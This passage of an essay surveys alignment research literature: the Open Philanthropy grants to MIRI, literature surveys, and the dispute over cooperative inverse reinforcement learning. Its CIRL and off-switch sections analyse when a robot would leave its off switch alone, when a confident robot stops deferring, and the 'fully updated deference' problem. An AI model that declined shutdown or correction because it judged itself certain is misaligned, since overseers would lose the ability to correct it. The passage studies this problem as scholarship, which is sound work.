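In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI in more depth after two. But in October 2017, sooner than planned, it recommended $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

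The new grant was $1.25 million a year. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and it depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it skeptical of the research on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the work had some real chance of proving extremely valuable. When it added $2.65 million in 2019, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

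One enthusiastic expert had therefore strongly influenced Open Philanthropy, though eight outsiders and four advisers had mostly been lukewarm over the preceding year. Open Philanthropy did not quote the expert's review or say whether the expert had compared logical induction with earlier work.

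## Literature surveys that connect alignment research with academic fields

The specialist who listed nine works on delayed feedback for Open Philanthropy helped one group of authors. A literature survey can help every later author in a field, because newcomers to a problem often read a survey first, follow its references and learn from it whom to credit. If a survey omits an older result, later papers may omit it too.

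Surveys of alignment research have appeared since at least 2013, in a journal, at a conference, in preprints and on LessWrong. Some would be much more useful than others to someone who has just written about logical uncertainty or decision theory and wants to know who had the same ideas first.

### How a work gets into a survey

A surveyor decides what the survey is about, searches for works that fit, chooses which to keep and sorts them under headings. A work can be left out at any of these steps. If a forum writer proposes a probability rule and a logician published nearly the same rule in the 1980s, the survey might omit either work.

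*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* is a good example of how such a survey is made, because its team published the procedure. The team belongs to the research group Arb Research, and this was its third yearly review for forum readers. The team calls the review shallow because its members aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry.

The team covered technical work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. This limit is sensible for a yearly review, but it excludes older work such as the logician's, and someone who reads every edition will still see only a few recent years of work. The team also used only public information, so the review could not include research that an organization keeps private, as MIRI did after 2018.

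The team explains in *Methodology* that it collected every arXiv preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. It added the papers of about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts filed under AI, several people's lists of links and a year of Twitter. The forum writer's post would be included automatically, but a logician's 2025 paper on the same question would be included only if it used one of those three phrases, the logician was among the 120, or somebody linked to it. The team also had to remove unrelated papers on sequence indexing, which the keyword search had presumably returned because comparing long strings of data is also called "alignment".

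The team then discarded well over half of the links it had gathered. In one place it says it gathered more than 2,000, and in another more than 3,000. It gives the number it kept as about 700 or about 800. The team used a language model to remove links that looked irrelevant and to propose headings for the rest. Because the model made systematic omissions, people went through the remaining links by hand.

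The team admits that it mostly covered "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody could already write a paper about. This limitation affects agent foundations more than most subjects, because MIRI's leaders valued deconfusion, which by their own account often can't be written up as a paper. The team warns readers not to take an omission as strong evidence that a work is irrelevant.

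Sorting is the step people notice least. The team divided its links among roughly 70 research agendas, each with a short description. The description for agent foundations mentions agency, optimization strength, decision theory, abstractions and concepts. Somebody who searched the page for "logical uncertainty" or "logical omniscience" would find neither phrase and might conclude that nobody had worked on the topic that year. The team reduces this problem by letting a work appear under more than one heading.

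Even a work that gets through every step can be hard to find if its reference is wrong. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with an entry in the 2025 review, reported that the links to its three listed works were correct but that a language model seemed to have invented the titles. The entry also listed a critique that did not appear to exist. Human editors make reference errors too. In 2015 the journal *Physica Scripta* printed corrections to 33 references in a survey of AI risk, many of them to personal websites and blog posts.

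### What the earlier surveys were for

The survey with the 33 corrections started at MIRI. Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser posted *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* on LessWrong, and many readers sent comments, according to the LessWrong post that announced the finished report. One of them was glad that it discussed Mark Waser's work, which they vaguely remembered as missing from an earlier draft. Readers are much more likely to make this kind of check on a survey draft than on an ordinary post, because they can look for a particular name.

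Kaj Sotala, who had been a researcher at MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, released *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* as a MIRI technical report in 2013. Muehlhauser was no longer an author. Sotala called it the first comprehensive survey of what people had said about the risks of artificial general intelligence. MIRI said it published the report itself because 60 pages was too long for a journal.

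That turned out to be too pessimistic. *Physica Scripta* received a version in April 2014, accepted it in November and published it online in December. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015) runs to 33 pages and has at least 313 references, up from more than 250. The list includes LessWrong posts and Overcoming Bias essays alongside journal articles, so forum writers got credit in an academic journal. However, it is a physics journal, and a philosopher or economist would not look there first.

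Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of the most important books on the subject, came out in 2014, after the authors had written their survey. They said in a footnote that they had no time to take proper account of it. Most readers would have heard of Bostrom anyway, but not of a little-known author whose work came out too late for the survey.

Sotala and Yampolskiy collected proposals for dealing with the risk from artificial general intelligence and sorted them into things society could do, ways of confining an AI from outside, and ways of designing it to be safe. The survey covered work in economics, machine ethics and the psychology of human values. A theorem about logical uncertainty fits none of these categories, so a reader looking for one would have no obvious heading to check.

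Everitt, Lea and Hutter wrote *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) to give newcomers an accessible and current collection of references. They worked at the Australian National University and presented the survey at IJCAI, a large AI conference. The people they thanked for comments included Sotala and Ramana Kumar, MIRI's co-author on the theorem-proving paper.

Their most useful contribution was probably to match up different names for the same problem. They went through the research agendas of MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and others and noted where a problem appeared more than once. For example, "error-tolerant design" in MIRI's agenda is called "corrigibility" in another MIRI paper and is closely related to what DeepMind's researchers call "safe interruptibility". One of the alignment researchers in Thibodeau's survey later asked for this kind of help.

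Everitt and his colleagues also made some of these connections to academic fields. They pointed out that the problem of giving an AI the right goal is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure of performance stops being a good one once people optimize for it. They also related the goal problem to the principal-agent problem, which arises in economics when an employer cannot fully check what an employee does. Alignment researchers who know the term "principal-agent problem" can use it to find decades of work on contracts.

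Of the roughly 210 references, more than 20 are to work by MIRI or its researchers, and at least 13 are to work that Everitt or Hutter contributed to. The second figure is reasonable, since Hutter invented AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that several other researchers in the survey build on. But surveyors naturally know their own area best, so readers see more of it.

### Starting from the academic fields

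A survey that covers only works about AI safety will miss most of the older academic literature, which was written about other subjects. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) avoided this problem by choosing research directions that could help humanity survive the development of AI, whether or not they were about safety or ethics. They deliberately took their 29 directions from very different areas of AI research.

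Andrew Critch, who wrote the survey with David Krueger, was then at UC Berkeley and had co-written MIRI's paper on logical induction. Three years later, Krueger urged safety researchers to publish where academics could see their work.

Critch and Krueger's rule allowed them to include some unlikely sources. For a research direction on how an AI system could hand control back to people when it malfunctions, they cite experiments on how a robot should pass an object to a person, research on how drivers take over from self-driving cars, and a scheduling program that a group at the University of Southern California used for six months to arrange meetings and order meals. The program faced the same problem on a small scale because it had to decide when to wait for a person's answer and when to act alone, but a search for "AI safety" would probably not have found it.

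Critch and Krueger also added historical notes. Where they discuss shutting AI systems down, they quote Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who helped found the study of control systems. Wiener warned in 1960, long before MIRI existed, that a machine may act too fast for people to interfere in time.

Their entry on corrigibility is a good model of how to connect MIRI's work with academic research, because it covers the idea, the best-known attempt to realize it and two problems with that attempt in a few sentences. It starts with the 2015 definition by Soares and others, in which a corrigible system cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues then showed that a machine can have a reason to accept shutdown if it is unsure what people want, because a person's attempt to switch it off is evidence that it should stop. Ryan Carey replied in 2017 that this fails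 if the designers specify the machine's uncertainty badly. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and two others found that too much uncertainty makes the machine less useful.

The rule's weakness is that it relies on two people's sense of what might prove useful. Some of the influences on their thinking are also hard to trace. The acknowledgments generously thank 18 people, including Yudkowsky, Soares, Garrabrant and Demski, with whom Critch had talked about the subject for at least three hours without a break, but readers can't look up those conversations.

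Critch and Krueger recommend MIRI's 2014 agenda as further reading and credit it with introducing the concept of "alignment" for AI systems. They say that their own report, unlike MIRI's agenda, covers AI that serves several people at once and models of human thinking, and that it tries to avoid relying on the concept of superintelligence.

### The turn to machine learning

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the field after ChatGPT had drawn many more academics into it. The February 2024 edition has 24 authors, most of them at Peking University. They also run a website with tutorials and collections of papers and blog posts, and they promised to keep the survey up to date.

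The survey divides research into four areas: learning from human feedback, keeping a system reliable in situations unlike its training, testing and inspecting systems, and governance. Its case for studying alignment begins with the growing impact of systems based on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. The survey suits readers who want to know how companies train such models, but it doesn't treat agent foundations as a separate area.

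The survey cites MIRI's 2014 agenda on the first page of its introduction, as one of three examples of alignment research. Its account of how AI systems could go wrong also draws on writers from the forums, such as Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo. It doesn't cover the mathematics, so readers who want that will have to follow the reference to the agenda.

The table sets the surveys side by side. The academic fields in it are those most prominent in each.

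| Survey | Where it appeared | Size | Academic fields | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | MIRI report, then *Physica Scripta* | More than 300 references | Economics, machine ethics, psychology | No category of its own |
| Everitt and colleagues | IJCAI | About 210 references | Reinforcement learning, economics, moral philosophy | Short passages on decision theory, logical uncertainty and self-reference |
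| Critch and Krueger | Preprint | 29 research directions | Game theory, cognitive science, robotics | Corrigibility, agents that read each other's code, and a comparison with MIRI's agenda |
| Ji and colleagues | Preprint | Four research areas | Machine learning, AI governance | MIRI's agenda cited in the introduction |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* | LessWrong and a website | About 800 links | Mostly machine learning | An entry with 10 works, and related entries |

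### Looking up three problems

A forum writer who wants help with logical uncertainty can find both an academic predecessor and MIRI's work in the 2018 survey by Everitt and colleagues. They introduce the problem of logical omniscience and cite a 2004 article by the philosopher Haim Gaifman. They then discuss MIRI's logical induction, which they call "an impressive model", and mention the hope that it will show how to bet on the 50th digit of π before calculating it.

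The survey cites Gaifman only for the problem. His title, "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements", shows that he was also working on a solution, but the survey doesn't compare his approach with MIRI's. Finding out how close he came requires reading his article.

Older articles, such as Ian Hacking's from 1967, aren't in the survey's reference list. A reader can still find Hacking's in two steps, because Everitt and his colleagues cite MIRI's 2017 conference paper on logical uncertainty, which cites it. A short survey doesn't need to name many predecessors if the papers it recommends have good references.

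Their paragraph on decision theory is less helpful. They call causal decision theory and its main rival, evidential decision theory, the most established theories. For these they cite only a 2015 paper by Everitt, Leike and Hutter, which extends both to a series of choices. They then introduce MIRI's functional decision theory, which they say "appears to avoid all known weaknesses" of the other two, and cite the paper in which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed it.

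The reference list includes none of the philosophers who developed the older theories, not even Gibbard and Harper, whose Death in Damascus case MIRI's researchers used. Everitt and his colleagues also cite no one who had independently assessed the new theory. A newcomer would reasonably conclude that philosophers had left an obvious gap and MIRI had filled it. That might be right, but they would need to read the philosophers' papers to judge.

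The authors were academics and published at an academic conference, so working in academia doesn't guarantee that a writer will find the older literature. They covered reinforcement learning, on which Everitt and Hutter had published, much better than philosophy.

A third problem shows that survey writers can reach the same topic from opposite directions. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. If each player instead submits a computer program that can read the other's code before it chooses, some programs can safely cooperate. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a "program equilibrium" as a pair of programs that neither player would want to replace after seeing the other's.

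Everitt and his colleagues refer to this research when they discuss whether an AI would want to change its goals. An agent might do so, for example, to convince others that it will honor its contracts. They cite a 2014 paper by LaVictoire and other MIRI researchers but don't cite Tennenholtz. His term is in the MIRI paper's title, so a reader could find his work by searching for the term.

Critch and Krueger start with the academic work, crediting Tennenholtz with the concept, and Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass with the point that people and institutions are usually a little transparent to one another. They cite Critch's own 2019 paper for programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, but do not mention LaVictoire's paper in either of the two research directions where they discuss these programs. A reader of their account alone might credit Critch with an idea that came from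 earlier work at MIRI and that he had developed further.

The other surveys help less with these problems. The 2025 *Shallow review* lists one year's work, so it is unlikely to include Gaifman, Gibbard or Tennenholtz. A reader would find them through it only if one of the new papers cites them.

### Citing the survey instead of the work

Everitt and his colleagues used Sotala and Yampolskiy's article to find some earlier work, and left readers to find other earlier work through it. In their introduction, they describe the article as an extensive earlier survey and say that they will provide newer references. At the end of their chapter on public policy, they refer readers to it for more.

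The 2018 survey leaves much of the literature to the older one, as their reference lists show. The 33 references that *Physica Scripta* corrected in the older survey are all to works by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard, the economist Robin Hanson, and Yudkowsky. Only four of those works are also in the 2018 list, three by Yudkowsky and one by Hibbard.

Everitt and his colleagues cite none of the six works by Hanson. In one of them, Hanson considers whether people should vote on values and bet on beliefs, meaning that voters would decide what counts as a good outcome and betting markets would predict which policies would bring it about. This proposal might well interest readers who want to know how to govern AI, but they will come across it only if they follow the survey's pointer to Sotala and Yampolskiy.

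These 33 works are not a fair sample of the older survey, and the newer one had to cover a lot of recent research. Citing one survey instead of a dozen works is also normal for general background. It does more harm when one of those works is the closest predecessor of a new result, because readers then can't see how the new result differs from it.

It is harder to tell whether later authors found particular papers through a survey, since they seldom say. A copied misprint can show that they did, so one could test this by looking for the uncorrected versions of those 33 references in papers written after 2014.

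The *Shallow review* is meant to help readers go beyond its summaries by looking things up, learning about standing criticisms and finding someone to ask for "actual information". One commenter wrote that it improves their understanding of the field every year. To find criticisms of a work, the team searched for LessWrong posts that link to it and papers that cite it on Google Scholar, but still thinks it missed many. Both searches would miss an academic who criticizes an idea without citing the post it came from.

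### Agent foundations in 2025

By late 2025, agent foundations was a small part of the work a survey had to cover. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 10 works under agent foundations and 57 under attacking current models to expose their faults. Entries closely related to agent foundations add 4 works on whether an agent can trust its successors, 10 on natural abstractions and 6 on a mathematical theory of learning agents. Even with these included, agent foundations makes up less than 4% of the review's roughly 800 links, though some works may appear more than once.

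Kirchner and his colleagues found in 2022 that foundations made up the largest cluster of alignment research. Their figure and Arb Research's don't measure the same thing, because they gathered everything they could from the forum, while Arb Research lists only works it considers worthwhile. Research on language models has also grown enormously since 2022.

The size of a yearly list depends heavily on how hard its makers search. Arb Research's review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The team estimates in *Methodology* that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have taken the list from 300 links to 360. Most of the other 440 probably came from searching harder, as the team suggests, and from covering a wider set of topics. An author who relied on the 2024 edition would therefore probably have missed many works that were already available.

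## The dispute over how LessWrong treated cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

LessWrong's writers discussed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) for years, but its lead author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, says that most of those he met had misunderstood it.

### A game with one shared goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined CIRL as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the human might want and updates these probabilities by watching what the human does. Stuart Russell, one of the four authors, co-wrote a standard AI textbook and leads CHAI, a research center at Berkeley.

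In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert and infers her goal, assuming that she pursues it efficiently. The CIRL paper shows that this assumption can leave both the human and the robot worse off. In its example, the human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

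Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that started with no information about θ, and assumed she had chosen what was best working alone, would place θ between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 more paperclips, for a total reward of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot infers that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. She gives up 0.04 on her own turn to teach the robot her preferences, and this raises the total by about 3.2.

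Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the game as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a robot's values with a person's. They also proved that the best pair of strategies can be found by solving a POMDP, a standard problem in which a single agent can't fully observe its situation. But they warned that finding this pair is different from "solving" the game, because a real human and robot can't agree on their strategies beforehand.

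The paper has a good related-work section. For example, it explains that Fern and others had already studied a robot helping a person with a hidden goal, but had treated the person as part of the robot's surroundings, so she had no reason to teach the robot. It also compares CIRL with economists' principal-agent models, where problems arise partly because employees have their own desires.

### When a robot leaves its off switch alone

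Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same idea to shutdown. A robot has a plan worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the chance that she lets a plan of value U go ahead.

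Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 6, because she stops every bad plan. So Δ is 4, and the robot leaves the switch alone. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that with such a human Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

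But if she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot prefers to wait only if e is below 40%. If the robot were 95% sure that the plan was good, the limit would be 5%. In this example, the robot defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is, and a robot that is certain does not defer to anyone who might err. The paper's own example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

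"The Off-Switch Game" cites MIRI's 2015 paper on the shutdown problem, by Soares and others, whose best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The paper explains that its robot does better because it treats the human's choice as evidence about what she wants. It concludes that an appropriate level of uncertainty "leads to safer designs", which is a much weaker claim than that uncertainty solves alignment.

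### The argument on Twitter

Hadfield-Menell argued about all this with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, over several days on Twitter. The exchange probably dates from around 2025, because Andrew Critch, who joined in, spoke of the roughly two years since the release of GPT-4 (March 2023).

Hadfield-Menell first said that an economist had posted a theoretical paper on LessWrong and had given up on alignment after commenters attacked the paper's assumptions and ignored what followed from them. He wouldn't name the economist, and Habryka suspected that the story left something out, so Hadfield-Menell turned to his own work.

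He said that CIRL was a language for stating a class of alignment problems precisely, so that people could compare ideas about them. He had never thought it was a solution, yet for ten years people from LessWrong visited his lab and approached him at workshops and conferences to persuade him that it wasn't one. He also complained that the community had made little connection to research on partial observability, which was part of his broader criticism that it was closed to researchers with different intellectual commitments.

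Habryka answered that LessWrong had over 100 posts and at least 500 comments on CIRL, and that five or more researchers had worked on it full-time for years. He had read the paper more than five times and spent over 50 hours on the subject. He thought CIRL had received more attention than it deserved.

Habryka also blamed Russell for the misunderstanding. Russell had a far larger audience than Hadfield-Menell and, Habryka said, promoted CIRL as solving huge parts of the alignment problem. As an example, Habryka quoted a statement by Russell or his colleagues that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. This is roughly true in the model if the human never errs. But somebody who read only the quoted statement would not learn about the toddler, and could reasonably object that uncertainty isn't enough, an objection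 that doesn't apply to the paper.

Hadfield-Menell wanted LessWrong to "judge my ideas based on the papers I write". Habryka replied that he would judge them by everything available, including talks, books and what co-authors said. He compared CIRL to a paper on a self-driving algorithm whose author also writes a blog post urging companies to put the algorithm in real cars. Hadfield-Menell said readers should in that case criticize the blog post and judge the algorithm by the paper.

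He is right that refuting Russell's broader claims doesn't refute the theorems. But someone who reads only the papers may not learn what the theorems are for. Hadfield-Menell thought the main lesson was that anyone proposing an alignment method should be able to explain how it keeps the AI appropriately uncertain about its goal. Habryka pointed out that the CIRL paper doesn't propose using the framework as such a standard. He came to understand that use better during the argument, after discussing the off-switch paper with Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher.

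Habryka also complained that he could find no comment by Hadfield-Menell about CIRL on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell said he had spent many hours explaining it to people in person and expected a hostile reception online. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who does post there, gave an example of what Hadfield-Menell might have faced. Yudkowsky had opened a reply to one of Kulveit's posts with "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise".

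That would put off many newcomers, but it is only one comment, and Habryka may be right that a post by Hadfield-Menell would have gone well. Readers could also have linked to a post whenever the misunderstanding came up again, which they couldn't do with private conversations.

### Lawrence Chan's account

Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student at CHAI, agreed with parts of both accounts. Hadfield-Menell had explained the framework view to him several times, starting around 2017, and Chan thought it was the straightforward reading of the paper. He regretted never writing it up for LessWrong. Rohin Shah had written it up in a series of posts on value learning, where he said that CIRL was not a blueprint for an aligned AI. The forum therefore had a correct reading, but Chan recalled little discussion of it.

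Chan agreed with Habryka that Russell had presented the idea differently, and added that Russell's views were more nuanced than his public statements. According to Chan, an informal survey by another CHAI student had found that two-thirds of respondents agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell in a published debate between them. Critics were therefore wrong to assume that Russell spoke for the whole center.

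Chan blamed both MIRI and CHAI. He said MIRI had been relatively uncharitable about the CIRL and off-switch papers, in person and in what people wrote on LessWrong and Arbital, an explanatory website. He also said that people at CHAI, himself included, hadn't tried very hard to explain themselves, apart from Hadfield-Menell and Shah.

Academics had trouble with the distinction too. Chan said that many papers from outside CHAI, and some from inside it, treated CIRL as an algorithm. He thought *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), was closer to that view. The paper used the human's knowledge of the reward to make CIRL games exponentially easier to solve, and dropped the assumption that the human acts rationally. Hadfield-Menell and Russell were among its authors, so an outsider could understandably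 have mistaken CIRL for a method for building robots.

In Chan's experience, peer reviewers did no better. They treated one of the center's framework papers as an algorithm paper and criticized it harshly. This weakens Hadfield-Menell's claim that other academics easily understood the idea, although he was mostly describing conversations, not reviews.

Chan thought that someone could have improved matters substantially with about 25 hours of work, by taking alignment proposals that LessWrong readers already cared about and analyzing them as CIRL games. Without such examples, he thought, most readers wouldn't see what the framework was for, even if a paper repeatedly described its contribution as a framework.

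### Amount, accuracy and use

Habryka and Hadfield-Menell were partly arguing past each other, because attention to a paper can be plentiful and still be inaccurate or unproductive.

Habryka's figures mostly measure the amount of engagement. They are good evidence that LessWrong didn't ignore CIRL, and Hadfield-Menell offered no competing figures on this point. But 500 comments could all repeat the same mistake. Chan guessed that the typical commenter hadn't read the paper, while Habryka and a few others had.

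Hadfield-Menell's complaint is mainly about accuracy. Most of his evidence comes from conversations nobody else can check, and many of the people in them may have been responding to Russell. He did give one example that directly concerns a paper. In a critique that cited a 2017 paper by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others, Ryan Carey wrote that he would relax an assumption to allow for misspecification, meaning that the robot's model of human preferences might be wrong in some basic way. Hadfield-Menell took this to imply that the earlier paper hadn't addressed the possibility, although its abstract stated that it had. Carey didn't quite say that, but a reader could easily get that impression, and Russell's public statements don't explain this example.

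A better test, which neither man had run, would be to sample the 100 posts and check what each attributes to the paper against the paper's text. This would also show how many posts were about the paper at all, and how many were about Russell's book.

Use is harder to judge, because people can use a model by criticizing it. In two papers, researchers kept the off-switch problem but changed the assumptions they disliked. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rewrote the game so that Nature picks the plan's value at the start with known probabilities, a standard way to handle a player's uncertainty about the rules. It also stressed that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) called that version more rigorous but artificial, and replaced it with a game in which one player's actions reveal private information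 to the other.

LessWrong's main objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was the "problem of fully updated deference": a robot that has learned nearly everything it can about what people want may have no further reason to let them correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already accepted this limit of the model. They had shown that the robot's incentive to defer shrinks to zero as its uncertainty does, and Hadfield-Menell said he understood the problem.

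Hadfield-Menell dismissed Carey's critique as a long way of introducing new assumptions. The academic follow-ups also introduced new assumptions, so this alone doesn't discredit the critique. His better argument was about how people responded. If uncertainty about goals is important but insufficient, he expected people to study how to preserve it in an AI system, but he thought LessWrong had mostly used the framework to tell others to stop working on it. Habryka replied that many talented people had worked on CIRL and later regretted the time they spent. By the end, he accepted that the use Hadfield-Menell had in mind had received little attention, and called this sad.

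### What they said about citation and peer review

Hadfield-Menell thought LessWrong should adopt some academic habits, including standards for related work, peer-reviewed conferences and more respect for small follow-up studies. In his view, the main value of peer review is that it makes a community maintain a body of work that meets some minimum standard of evidence. He didn't know what the equivalent standard was on LessWrong, and worried that it was "will Eliezer like it".

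One participant suggested that the Alignment Forum and LessWrong's yearly selection of about 50 posts already served as such a body of work, but agreed that the community should be better about citing related work. Selecting good posts doesn't ensure that anyone has compared them with older research.

Esben Kran, another participant, said that papers on existential risk had sometimes brought LessWrong notation into fields that had existed for 60 years, without learning what was already there. Arun Jose replied that he more often saw academics enter alignment without even a basic literature review. Hadfield-Menell agreed that this was true of recent arrivals, but said he had read a lot from 2014 to 2016.

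Habryka defended the forum, saying it was much easier for outsiders to enter than a journal, where they might wait six months for a confused rejection. Kran answered that machine-learning venues usually respond within a month. Hadfield-Menell admitted that the reviewing system had deteriorated badly, but still wanted to keep anonymous criticism and a shared standard for accepted work.

Habryka and Critch also disagreed about whether reviewers should know who wrote a paper. Habryka thought that hiding the names had probably harmed science, because an author's record helps readers judge, for example, whether to trust experimental data. Critch, who had worked with both MIRI and CHAI, thought that paying attention to authors made it harder for LessWrong to evaluate arguments on their merits. CIRL illustrates his concern, because readers who had heard Russell's claims expected to find them in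 the paper.

Hadfield-Menell said that his experience influenced how much he cited LessWrong and whether he recommended it to his students.

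## Academic papers, conferences and journals in agent foundations outside MIRI

Hadfield-Menell told Habryka that LessWrong needed peer review and a standard for related work. He and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, are now senior editors of a new journal for alignment research. Hadfield-Menell also co-chaired an alignment track at a large AI conference in January 2026. People who work on the kind of questions MIRI studies therefore have more places to send a paper than they did in 2018, when MIRI began keeping most of its results private.

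In the forum post *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, the author complained that newcomers had no equivalent of submitting a paper, since upvotes partly measured popularity and a good post earned no credibility outside the field. One commenter replied that researchers in this tradition had no shared standards for judging each other's work, so any credibility from something like a paper "would likely be fake".

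Another commenter wanted far more contact with academics and gave the example of Cartesian frames. Garrabrant's framework represents an agent's possible choices, the possible states of its surroundings, and the outcome of each combination. The commenter said that academics study the same structures under the name "Chu spaces". Finding a referee who knew Chu spaces would take some work, but could save an author a lot of it.

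### Safety research at machine-learning conferences

Most of the recent growth in published safety research has been at the big machine-learning conferences. The counts below cover three of them, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified every accepted paper as about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract.

| Year | Safety papers | Safety share of all papers | All accepted papers |
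|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Little of this growth has been in agent foundations. The model classified 27 of the 2,328 safety papers from all eight years as agent foundations and 657 as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained system.

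These figures leave out journals, other conferences, workshop papers, preprints and forum posts, where one would expect to find most agent foundations work. The model may also have missed papers whose abstracts don't mention safety. Kumar and Fallenstein's theorem-proving paper didn't mention its AI motivation, and the model could easily put a similar paper today in another category.

Totals also depend heavily on what counts as safety. *The state of global AI safety research*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 30,000 safety-related articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, including work on subjects such as gender bias and data poisoning. By the narrower count, the three conferences accepted 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022.

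Many of the new authors seem to have little connection to the forum community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text had one, though the search probably missed some links. These authors may well know the machine-learning literature better than forum writers, but there is no reason to expect them to know more logic or decision theory.

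AAAI, another large AI conference, had a special track on alignment at its January 2026 meeting. Authors submitted full papers by 1 August 2025 and got a final decision about 14 weeks later, on 8 November. In its call for papers, AAAI (2025) listed "Engagement with existing literature" as one of four criteria for reviewers, but did not require a separate related-work section.

The criterion asks whether a paper places itself within the field of AI alignment and describes earlier approaches to the problem. This would help with Arun Jose's complaint about academics who enter alignment without a basic literature review. It would help less with the opposite complaint, because a paper on logical uncertainty could satisfy the wording by discussing MIRI's work without mentioning Gaifman's 2004 article. A referee who knew the article might still bring it up.

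### The ILIAD conferences

ILIAD is a series of conferences on the mathematical side of alignment. About 120 people came to the first one, which ran for a week in Berkeley from 28 August 2024. Participants could propose and lead their own sessions. The speakers named in *Announcing ILIAD* included Garrabrant, Wentworth and Kosoy, whose work was already familiar to forum readers, and the physicist James Crutchfield.

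The organizers also published proceedings, which they hoped would connect the Alignment Forum with academia. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, their 2025 progress report, they listed complaints academics make about alignment research, including that it reinvents the wheel and neglects prior literature. They listed as many complaints about academics, such as that they are slow and avoid the hard problems, and found "substantial truth" in many on both sides. They thought an ideal journal would force authors to compare their work with the existing literature.

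The first proceedings were not well set up to do this. The organizers randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For example, a paper proposing a new rule for assigning probabilities to unproved statements might have gone to a neural network researcher who had never heard of the logician from the 1980s. The organizers also found it harder than expected to hold papers to a consistent standard, much as the commenter on MIRI-style research would have predicted. The nine workshop papers came out more than eight months after the conference.

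For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organizers planned to post submissions publicly, accept reviews from volunteers and finish within two months. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short account for readers of what the paper does, where it is weak and how it relates to earlier work. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors.

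*An Alignment Journal*, whose editors also helped run ILIAD's proceedings, reproduces three of these abstracts. In one, an anonymous reviewer called a paper on random neural networks "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though still useful. Such abstracts can be more informative than a related-work section, because authors have a reason to be less blunt about their own work.

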